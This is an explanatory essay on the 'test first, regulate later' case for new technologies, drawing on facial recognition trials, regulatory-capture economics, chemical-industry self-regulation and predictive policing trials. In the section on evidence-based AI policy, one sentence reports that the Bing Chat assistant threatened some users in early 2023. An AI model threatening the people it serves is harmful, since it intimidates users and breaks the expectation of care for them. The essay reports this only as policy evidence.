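# Sellers' self-interest in the case for testing new AI first and regulating it later

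## What "test first, regulate later" means and who argues for it

Governments often have to decide how to treat a new technology before anyone knows much about its effects. One option, the trial-then-regulate position, is to keep trying the technology out in real use and write binding rules later, based on what the trials show. People have argued for this in disputes over predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved, which police use to direct their officers), facial recognition, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Its advocates include vendors (companies that sell or license the technology, or expect to) as well as academics and journalists with no product on the market.

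Alistair Enser, chief executive of the British security installer Reliance High-Tech, gave a vendor's version of the argument in *A ban on facial recognition is not the answer* (2022): "Better to have the self-administered systems today than no systems at all". He was writing about live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of faces the operator is looking for. The barrister Matthew Ryder had just published a legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calling for a halt to public use of the technology until new legislation was in force. Enser agreed with much of the review and wanted legislation, a properly resourced, independent national regulator, and accuracy standards, but he opposed the halt.

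### The argument and its rivals

Advocates of testing first argue that the technology carries risks, but that nobody yet knows how large they are or who will bear them. Laboratory work cannot answer these questions, they say, because the effects depend on how police officers, customers and bystanders behave around the system, which only real use shows. They conclude that trials should continue and that lawmakers should regulate once they have something to base the law on.

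A trial here means a limited use of a technology, described by its organizers as a way to learn about it. Companies and police forces also use the terms "pilot" and "proof of concept". Some trials involve only volunteers, but an operational trial includes people who did not volunteer and face real consequences, such as being stopped in the street or arrested.

Even if only real use reveals the risks, that is not enough to justify regulating later, because a legislature could first pass a short law specifying who may run trials, on what conditions, and who can end them. Supporters of "regulate later" must also assume that early law would block the trials or fix the wrong rules in place. Enser made a version of this argument when he wrote that legislation cannot cover every use and that, since technology keeps developing, a halt until the law catches up might never end. But if the law never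 catches up, the self-administered systems in his own proposal would keep running without the regulator he says he wants.

Three other policies compete with this one. Ryder's was a moratorium, which halts use or sale for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Another is permission before any use, where a regulator or court must approve the technology or each deployment of it, much as medicines regulators approve drugs. The third is a ban, which ends the use and sets no conditions for its return. The legal scholar Asress Gikay (2022) reported in *Facial recognition* that a University of Cambridge team wanted a broad ban on police use of facial recognition in Britain, and that twelve campaign groups had asked the European Union for a complete ban. Gikay (2025) pointed out in *Policing Facial Recognition* that the EU's AI Act instead lets police use live facial recognition for serious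 crimes such as terrorism.

Opponents of a moratorium tend to blur it into a ban. *Writing off facial recognition could write off our future growth*, an editorial against the Ryder Review in the London business newspaper City AM, described the proposed moratorium as an outright ban until legislators got round to regulating. Under a moratorium, the people who want the technology have to wait for the law, whereas trial-then-regulate leaves the people whose faces are scanned waiting for it.

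### The Collingridge dilemma

The whole dispute rests on a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could have changed it easily, but nobody could have predicted how it would affect city air. By the time everyone could see the pollution, whole economies depended on cars.

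Supporters of trials base their case on the first half of the dilemma, that people know too little about a technology at the start. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) distinguishes two ways of dealing with this ignorance. The first is anticipation, in which researchers try to work out the consequences early and design around them. Surprises still happen, though, and attention can drift to thrilling but unlikely scenarios. Van de Poel cites the fear that tiny self-copying robots would consume all matter on Earth, which distracted people from more ordinary questions about nanotechnology. The second is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens, and correct course. Earlier versions of this idea include Karl Popper's "piecemeal" social reform and the political scientist Charles Lindblom's account of policy as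 trial and error.

The second half of the dilemma is a problem for the trial-then-regulate position. Every camera a police force buys and every officer it trains makes the technology harder to give up, so a trial can leave the force less able to act on the results. Collingridge recognized this problem. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite his dilemma but far fewer engage with his remedies, which included keeping other options open and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. He held that a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few large units and specialized infrastructure. His work therefore supports small, reversible trials, but not rollouts that are merely called trials.

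Van de Poel turned this into a list of sixteen conditions, drawn from codes for medical experiments on people. Experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Individual consent, the usual safeguard in medicine, works badly here because nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect, and requiring consent from them all would give each person a veto. Van de Poel instead requires approval by a democratically legitimate body and gives subjects the right to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Withdrawing is difficult in street trials of facial recognition, since passers-by have to notice the camera in time to avoid it.

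### The case from people with nothing to sell

Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, has made the most detailed case from outside the industry. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), he proposes an incremental approach, in which lawmakers adjust existing rules step by step as evidence comes in. He argues that rules should fit a single sector, in this case policing, and be enforced by a regulator that knows it. Lawmakers should start from existing law, because human rights, data protection, equality and tort law already bind the police. They should act on evidence of actual harm rather than conjecture, and they should prefer flexible instruments, such as codes of practice, to statutes that take Parliament years to change.

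His best precedent comes from American consumer credit. When lenders began to automate decisions, regulators applied decades-old laws. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined one company, Conduent, $1.1 million after its automated reporting put errors into the files of more than a million borrowers. The example shows that regulators can apply old laws to new technology. But the approach depends on regulators having binding rules to apply and the power to punish, as the Bureau already did.

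Gikay tests his view on the London police trials of 2016 to 2019. An independent review of six deployments found that eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, or 19 percent, a figure campaigners have emphasized. Gikay prefers to count only the people whom officers stopped. Officers dismissed 16 of the matches on sight and checked the identity of 22 people, of whom eight were the right person (36 percent) and 14 were not. He calls finding eight wanted people a good result for public safety. Counting only the people stopped is reasonable if the question is who suffered from the errors, but most of the stops were still mistakes, and he doesn't say how low the success rate would have to be for the result to be bad.

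He also concedes that incremental adjustment may not be enough where there is no existing rule to adjust. Britain, for example, had no law requiring developers to meet standards on bias or transparency.

By January 2026 the British government was consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) argued that bans and moratoria "preclude generating the empirical evidence necessary for designing effective regulation", the premise on which the case for testing first depends. If ministers had adopted them, he wrote, police would not have gained years of experience, arrested more than 900 wanted people in one year, or had two independent audits of how the software treats different groups.

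He wants primary legislation, a rule that minor offenses alone cannot justify a deployment, and an independent body that can inspect equipment, require testing before use and enforce its standards. Most deployments, however, would still need only a senior police officer's approval. In 2022 he wanted a court or similar body to authorize every deployment, and wrote that this "should not be a police decision". He justifies the softer rule in 2026 by saying there is no evidence that the internal system is failing. This reasoning follows the incremental method, which puts the burden of proof on whoever says that the current practice does harm.

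That burden can be heavy when the people who run the technology also hold the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this point in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* against a related view, that governments should not regulate AI until they have solid evidence of harm. Supporters of that view include the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, California's governor Gavin Newsom and the technology investor Martin Casado. They do not all propose trials, but companies are already selling AI products, so people keep using them while governments wait for evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof makes proof harder to get. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in early 2023. Real use did reveal the problem, as supporters of testing first would expect, but Microsoft never published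 a report on the causes. They add that a clean record can mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

Their remedy distinguishes two kinds of law that the phrase "regulate later" conflates. A government may well want strong evidence before it restricts what a technology can do. It needs much less evidence to require companies to document their systems and disclose what goes wrong, because these rules produce the evidence needed to decide on restrictions. Gikay's objection to moratoria does not apply to such rules, because they allow the trials to continue.

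Real use also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns much. In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, the legal scholars Yeung and Li studied police trials of live facial recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice, and concluded that the trials failed to show clear benefits. If they are right, the moratorium's opponents cannot assume that years of use have produced useful evidence.

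### What a seller's motive does and does not prove

Dismissing Enser's argument because he sells the equipment would be what logic textbooks call a circumstantial ad hominem, which answers a position by alleging that self-interest lies behind it. The textbooks usually call such attacks irrelevant to whether the position is sound, as the philosopher David Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. The trial-then-regulate argument has the same steps whether a vendor or a law lecturer makes it. Enser and Gikay even draw the same analogy, to closed-circuit television cameras, which people once objected to but Britain later came to accept.

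A seller's self-interest does bear on his testimony. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock notes that casting doubt on a statement made on someone's say-so is a response to a statement, not to an argument. When Enser reports that his customers mostly feel able to manage the risks, readers who weren't there have only his word for it, and his interest in the sale is a good reason to want a second source. Most legislators are in the same position with any technical claim. *Expertise and public policy*, a Parliament of Australia guide for lawmakers, advises non-experts to ask about an expert's interests and track record because they can assess these even when they can't assess the claim itself.

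Sellers' interest is sometimes hard to see. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. They also compare such calls with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' past demands for more research. The comparison shows that companies have used this form of argument to stall, but not that any given call for evidence is a stalling tactic. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes such a call alike.

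A vendor can also shape a regulator's decision with true information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. When the vendor runs the trial or supplies most of its data, the regulator may have little other evidence.

### Four questions about any trial

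The motives behind a trial are weak evidence of its quality, so it is better to judge the trial by who designed and evaluated it, how they set it up and what came of it. Yeung and Li argue that organizers should state a trial's purpose and measure of success in advance, and should specify whether they are testing the software's accuracy or its usefulness. A camera can match faces very accurately without helping the police much.

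It also matters whether the trial or deployment had a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which it must end. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats the possibility of stopping as part of what makes something an experiment. Without that possibility, a "trial" is only the early period of permanent use.

A stop rule is worth little if only people who want to continue can invoke it, so it matters who enforces it. Binding oversight means legal duties enforced by a body that is independent of both seller and user and has the power to refuse, suspend or punish. A police superintendent who approves the force's own deployments does not provide this, however careful the officer is, and neither does a company that promises to regulate itself.

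The last question is whether and when a binding rule followed, which is the plainest check on the promise to regulate later. London's police began trialling live facial recognition in 2016. Ten years later, Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* reported that British forces were still using it under policies the police had written themselves.

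## Why a seller can gain from calling for caution

Economists and political scientists have worked out several ways in which a company that sells a disputed technology can do better by admitting its risks than by playing them down. Depending on what it stands to gain, the company may ask for a strict law at once, offer voluntary measures to avoid a law, or propose a trial.

### Laws that suit the seller

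Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of it in 1971. In his model, established firms want regulation because a regulator can fix prices or keep newcomers out. They often get their way because the benefits go to a few companies while the costs are spread over the public. Suppose a rule would bring ten companies $100 million each and cost 50 million people $30 each. The public would lose $1.5 billion and the companies would gain only $1 billion, but each company would have reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would write to their legislator over $30.

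*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI. Policymakers who know they lack expertise go to people who have it, many of whom work for the companies.

Later writers have widened Stigler's idea. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By this definition, a bad law that no company asked for is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one. Weak rules or no rules can be capture, as can the strict rules Stigler had in mind.

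In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy, raising rivals' costs. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. A compulsory $10 million safety test would take 1 percent of the revenue of a firm with $1 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a firm with $20 million. The larger firm can then raise its prices or win customers from the smaller one. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, applies this reasoning to AI safety rules and points out that incumbents may find allies who have nothing to sell. Economists call these allies "Baptists", after the churches that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, which also benefited bootleggers. When a technology is new and lawmakers know little about it, campaigners can focus them on its dangers, and industry lobbyists can then shape the details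 of the law in their favor.

People disagree about how often technology companies lobby for rules that raise their rivals' costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that they have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules. A wish to raise rivals' costs may explain why some companies ask for regulation, but it cannot explain why a company would want more trials first, because a seller with that aim needs a binding law soon.

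### Voluntary measures that head off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models pre-emptive self-regulation, in which firms' voluntary restraint lowers the pressure for a stricter law. Getting a law passed is expensive for the people who want it, so the paper treats the public like a company deciding whether to enter a market. An established firm usually deters a newcomer by making entry less profitable, whereas an industry can deter a political campaign by making life without the law more tolerable.

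Suppose a law is worth 14 to the public and costs 10 to campaign for. People will campaign and come out 4 ahead. Now suppose the firms volunteer measures worth 5. The law would then add only 9, less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 5 instead of 4. The firms are also better off if their measures cost them less than the law would have.

This result would hold with other numbers too. To stop the campaign, the firms have to offer at least the law's value minus the cost of winning it, here 4, which is what the public would have netted by campaigning. Pre-emption therefore need not harm the public, and it saves everyone the expense of a political fight.

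That result depends on people knowing what the voluntary measures are worth and on firms keeping them up after the pressure has gone. If people believe the measures are worth 5, but firms keep their word only with probability *p*, the public can expect 5*p*, which is less than the 4 it gave up if *p* is below 80 percent. People who notice the broken promise can still campaign later, but the Collingridge dilemma implies that change may be harder by then.

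The model also takes the cost of campaigning as given. If the industry's lobbyists can raise it from 10 to 13, a campaign nets the public only 1, and an offer worth slightly more than 1 will stop it. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson have modeled a similar possibility, in which firms lobby for bad rules and then profit from being "good citizens" who behave better than the rules require. In their model, corporate responsibility can raise or lower social welfare, depending on how much it costs to capture the political process. The public also gains only in comparison with a law it had to fight for. If legislators would have passed the law without a campaign, the public would have received the full 14, so voluntary measures worth 5 leave it 9 worse off.

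Maxwell and his colleagues tested their theory on American data about releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. This fits the theory, although conservationists can also put pressure on a firm as customers or neighbors, even when no regulation is threatened.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tests this more directly, with experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This suggests that a small concession can be enough to stop a campaign for stricter rules. Whether people are right to be satisfied depends on what the firms do afterward.

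### What the chemical industry delivered

The best-known evidence on that question comes from Responsible Care, a program set up in 1989 by the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade association. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The association required its members, about 180 firms, to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, firms had to reduce their waste but could decide by how much. Firms graded their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks and had expelled nobody for falling short.

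In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and sector would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

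Large, well-known firms were more likely to join, and so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector. Members did not clean up faster after joining. In King and Lenox's main estimates, they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left after the start. King and Lenox therefore treat the harm as uncertain and the lack of benefit as better established.

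A comparison of the periods before and after 1990 supports the same conclusion. Non-members' annual emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by less than 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the public got cleaner air and water, but members of the voluntary program did not lead the decline. King and Lenox suggest that the program may even have helped by turning critics' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

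King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox conclude that voluntary programs probably need "informed outsiders" who can check on firms and punish them.

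In 2002, a chemical industry representative told The Duke Chronicle that the industry had replaced its old codes and added a compulsory security program with third-party verification. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform. The first decade of the industry's self-regulation program is therefore evidence only about promises without outside checks.

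### What a trial is worth, and to whom

A seller that proposes a trial offers information to the public. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better people can expect to do with it than without it. If nobody would act differently after learning the trial's result, the information has no value.

Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be worth +10 or −14 to society. Adopting it without testing would be worth −2 on average, so a government with no further information should not adopt it, which gives society 0. Now suppose a trial would reveal which kind of technology it is, at a loss to society of 1, including any harm to participants. Society would then continue using the technology and get 10 if it is good, or stop using it and get 0 if it is bad. That averages 5, or 4 after subtracting the loss from the trial.

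Now suppose that use continues after a bad result with probability *s*. The buyer may have trained its staff and signed a contract, or the officials who championed the technology may not want to admit a mistake. Society then loses 14 with probability *s* in half of all cases, an average loss of 7*s*, so the trial is worth 4 − 7*s*. This is negative when *s* exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent.

The seller earns 6 whenever use continues, whether the technology is good or bad. It can expect 3 from the chance of a good result and 3*s* from the chance that use continues despite a bad one, for a total of 3 + 3*s*. It earns nothing during a pause.

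| | Value to society | Value to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Trial, bad results always end use (*s* = 0) | 4 | 3 |
| Trial, *s* = 1/4 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Trial, *s* = 4/7 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Trial, bad results never end use (*s* = 1) | −3 | 6 |

The seller prefers every one of these trials to a pause, and would even if it paid the whole cost itself, since it would still expect at least 2. An honest company that will withdraw a harmful product and a cynical one that expects buyers to ignore the results will both support trials, so an observer can't infer anything about *s* from their support.

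Sellers' response to a stop rule is more informative. A binding rule that ends use after every bad result reduces *s* to zero, and the seller loses 3*s*. A seller with private reasons to think the technology has a 90 percent chance of being good expects to lose only 0.6*s*, so it can accept the rule more easily than a seller with doubts. Refusing the rule is weaker evidence of doubt than accepting it is of confidence, because real trials, unlike this one, sometimes fail good products, and a confident seller might reasonably object to a crude test.

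Acceptance means little, however, if the seller also controls the measurements. A harmful technology stays in use if the trial misses the harm or if officials ignore a bad result. If a trial misses 30 percent of harmful technologies, and officials ignore 40 percent of the bad results, *s* is 58 percent. The two failures together make the trial slightly worse than no trial, even though neither looks disastrous alone.

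The model also assigns a pause a value of 0, which is right only if the pause never ends, as Enser feared. Suppose instead that a moratorium leads to a trial with a binding stop rule, and that the delay reduces the benefit to society by 1. The moratorium is then worth 3, and an immediate trial is worth more only if *s* is below 1/7. Much of the disagreement over pauses comes from different guesses about whether a pause will end and whether a trial can be stopped.

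### Evidence from AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and his colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts to find out how companies were influencing American rules for general-purpose AI. The experts were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. Most interviewees did not think regulatory capture had already happened. Their main fear was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

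In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider) as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13. One expert worried that companies' published safety policies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, which is how pre-emptive self-regulation would look to a legislator. Another suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to catch up. These are informed opinions, not measurements of influence, and the interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered.

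Companies have also cited the need for more information as a reason to delay prescriptive laws. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They argue that such appeals to immature science can steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere, and Amodei's point could be correct. In terms of the trial model, his point shows that information is valuable but not what would happen after a bad result.

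Several of Wei's interviewees said that companies wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for general-purpose models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to be wary of such rules. In its model, one company creates a general-purpose system and specialists adapt it. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, while suitable standards for both the company and the specialists can improve both safety and performance. So even a binding law passed after a trial may leave the public worse off.

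*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of 27 mechanisms. The count is a poor guide to how common capture is, and the paper does not present it as one. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection that experts had already picked out as relevant, and 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, so calls for caution are not the industry's usual argument against rules.

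*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* tested the idea of information capture on 2,664 public comments about 40 proposed American AI rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited significantly more research and law. The result doesn't cover what companies say in private meetings, but it matches the interviews, in which one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information and nine mentioned companies managing it, usually by holding it back. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, von Knebel warns that some of the knowledge regulators need may be available only to people working close to the development of frontier AI.

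## Predictive policing, 2011–2026: free pilots, sellers' evidence and cancelled contracts

The best-known evidence on predictive policing came from people with a stake in the product. In November 2011 the Los Angeles police began an operational trial of a crime-forecasting algorithm whose inventors were founding a company, PredPol, to sell it. Other vendors offered police departments free trials, heavy discounts and help with grant applications, according to Joh's *Police Technology Experiments* (2025). Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported that by 2014, 38 percent of the departments in a national American survey said they used predictive policing, and 70 percent expected to adopt it within two to five years.

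There is no record of a seller of crime forecasts in these years asking for trials first and binding rules later. PredPol's website described its results as "proven", implying that there was little left to test. Police departments nevertheless tested the software in real use for years, with almost no law specific to it. The case therefore shows what trials achieve when nobody has agreed beforehand to act on the results.

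### How the forecasts work and how researchers score them

Some kinds of crime cluster in space and time. In the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, more than 100 burglaries between 2001 and 2005 took place within three hours and 200 meters of an earlier one. Place-based forecasting software divides a city into small squares, estimates the risk in each from past crime reports, and maps the riskiest squares for officers to patrol.

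PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in one square at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. Each earlier crime, at time *t*ᵢ, adds extra risk that fades at rate ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. Suppose a square normally has 0.01 burglaries a day, or about four a year, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A new burglary adds 0.02 to the daily rate, which triples to 0.03 and then falls to about 0.02 after a week. The software ranked all the squares every morning and gave the police the top 20.

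Analysts at London's Metropolitan Police used a much simpler forecasting method. They gave each crime from the past three weeks a weight of 3, 2 or 1, depending on how recent it was, and spread that weight over the surrounding map squares using similar weights for distance. They then added up the weights in each square and flagged the squares with the highest totals.

The simplest score for such a forecast is its hit rate, the percentage of all crimes that fall inside the flagged squares. A force could reach 100 percent by flagging the whole town, so researchers often divide the hit rate by the percentage of the area flagged, which gives the predictive accuracy index. Squares chosen at random would have an index of about 1. *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial* (Bryant, Azhar and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of four forecasting products in the English town of Reading. The best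 hit rate was 17.7 percent, with an index of 23.0. That product therefore flagged about 0.77 percent of the town (17.7 divided by 23.0), or 0.31 of its 40.39 square kilometers.

Vendors could inflate the index by including more empty land in the total area, as Bryant and colleagues point out. If Reading's boundary included another 40 square kilometers of crime-free fields, the index would double to about 46 with no improvement in the forecast.

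Neither score measures how often officers will find a crime in a flagged square, and a forecast can be 23 times better than chance but still wrong about nearly every square. The Reading test lasted 84 days, with three shifts a day and a separate forecast for each of four crime types, which makes 1,008 forecasts. Each forecast flagged between 5 and 14 squares, depending on the product. A hit rate of 17.7 percent means that 52 of the town's 293 crimes happened in flagged squares, so roughly one flagged square in 100 to one in 270 had the predicted crime in it.

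### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and his colleagues tested the algorithm's accuracy separately from its effect on crime. In the accuracy tests, the algorithm and a police crime analyst each picked 20 squares, 150 meters across, for every 12-hour shift. Kent Police, in southeast England, sent no patrols to either set during the 58 test days, so patrols could not distort the result by deterring crime. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method only on days when officers carried the other's map.

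| District | Area (km²) | Analyst's hit rate | Algorithm's hit rate | Algorithm's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 393 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 85.2 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 370 | 4.0% | 6.8% | 55.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 34 | 2.1% | 4.7% | 3.5 |

The algorithm's hit rate was 1.4 to 2.2 times the analysts'. The index is a poor way to compare places. The algorithm's hit rate was about twice as high in Maidstone as in Southwest, but its index was 24 times as high, mostly because Maidstone is much larger.

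The algorithm also beat simple maps of the past three or seven days' crimes. But in Southwest, 97 percent of the squares it picked one day were picked again the next, and 62 percent were still on the map a month later. The obvious comparison for such a stable forecast is a map of the past year's crimes. The researchers did not include one in these tests, although they cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat standard hotspot maps.

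Only the Los Angeles trial measured the effect on crime. It ran in three police divisions until January 2013 and produced 510 days of data. A random draw each morning decided whether a division's officers got the algorithm's map or the analyst's. The maps looked the same, and nobody told the officers there were two kinds. Officers visited the squares on the map when they had time and logged how long they stayed.

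On days when officers had the algorithm's maps, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, or 7.4 percent of the estimated 58 that would have occurred without the patrols. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4 percent figure compares patrols with no patrols. A police chief deciding whether to buy the software would want to know whether it beats the analysts the department already employs, and the trial couldn't settle that. PredPol's founders Brantingham and Mohler, writing with Valasik, acknowledged this in a 2018 follow-up, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* They begin by citing the trial as evidence that algorithms "double the amount of crime prevented". Two pages later they put the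 reductions at 7.4 percent for the algorithm and 3.5 percent for the analysts, and concede that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. By the published standard errors, the two estimates differ by about 0.8 of a standard error, and researchers usually look for about two.

In the Foothill division, police used the algorithm's map on 62 days and the analyst's on 62 others. They recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. If the algorithm's map had prevented twice as much crime as the analyst's, there should have been about 20 fewer crimes on its days, but chance could easily hide a difference of that size, so the trial was too small to show whether the software was better.

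The link between patrol time and crime could also arise because officers have less time to spare on days with a lot of crime. Long patrols would then coincide with low crime even if they deterred nobody. The draw doesn't rule this out, because it decided which map officers carried but not how long they spent in the squares.

Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, and five, including both founders, held its stock. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, which were trying the company's method. All seven disclosed these ties, and they published enough detail for readers to check their claims, which few other vendors have done.

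The 2018 follow-up examined a different worry, that forecasts lead police to arrest more people from minorities. In a simulation using drug arrests in Oakland, the researchers Lum and Isaac had shown how forecasts could create a feedback loop in which arrests in a square raise its forecast, which brings more officers, who make more arrests. Brantingham and colleagues reply that the Los Angeles forecasts used reports of burglaries and car crimes, which come mostly from victims. They found no significant difference in the ethnic makeup of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Arrests inside the flagged squares roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so did crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The comparison can show whether the algorithm was more biased than the analysts, but it can't detect any bias they shared.

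### Selling the results before they were in

PredPol was advertising results from Los Angeles before the trial had finished. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'*, which draws on an investigation by the newspaper SF Weekly, describes a page on the company's website headed "Proven Results". On that page, PredPol credited its software with a 13 percent fall in crime in Foothill, or about one crime a day. The figure came from a comparison with the previous year that stopped in May 2012. Such a comparison cannot separate the software's effect from ordinary fluctuation, which is why the researchers had randomized the maps.

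The same kind of evidence could also have counted against the product. In Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to try the method, recorded crime rose 20 percent from 2011 to 2012, the program's second year, then fell sharply in 2013. Techdirt points out that anyone who credits the software with the fall should also blame it for the rise.

Some customers had to help PredPol market its software. Alhambra, a city near Los Angeles, bought the software in 2012 for $27,500 under a contract that required the city to provide testimonials on request, introduce PredPol to other police agencies, host visitors from those agencies, and take part in joint marketing such as press conferences and trade shows. A department that has agreed to this will find it awkward to announce that the product doesn't work, and another department that calls for a reference will hear from someone contractually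 required to help promote it.

The Los Angeles police were PredPol's most valuable reference, although in response to a 2013 public records request they said they had no contract with the company. PredPol's sales literature gave other cities the contact details of Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police officer who co-authored the trial.

San Francisco's police technology chief, Susan Merritt, spent a year questioning the company about its software's effectiveness, and the city had not signed a contract by late 2013. Oakland turned the software down, and nearby Richmond cancelled its contract.

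### Evaluations by people who were not selling

In Shreveport, Louisiana, police staff built a forecasting model and tested it in 2012 with money from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, evaluated the experiment. The organizers matched similar police districts and randomly chose three to receive maps of the blocks most at risk of property crime. Three control districts kept sending officers to places with recent property crimes. Both groups had extra money for overtime.

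The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) reports no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a database of policing research, rates the study as rigorous, but the study had only six districts and could have missed a modest benefit. Like the Los Angeles trial, it did not show that forecasts reduce crime more than ordinary attention to recent trouble spots does, but no company was advertising its results.

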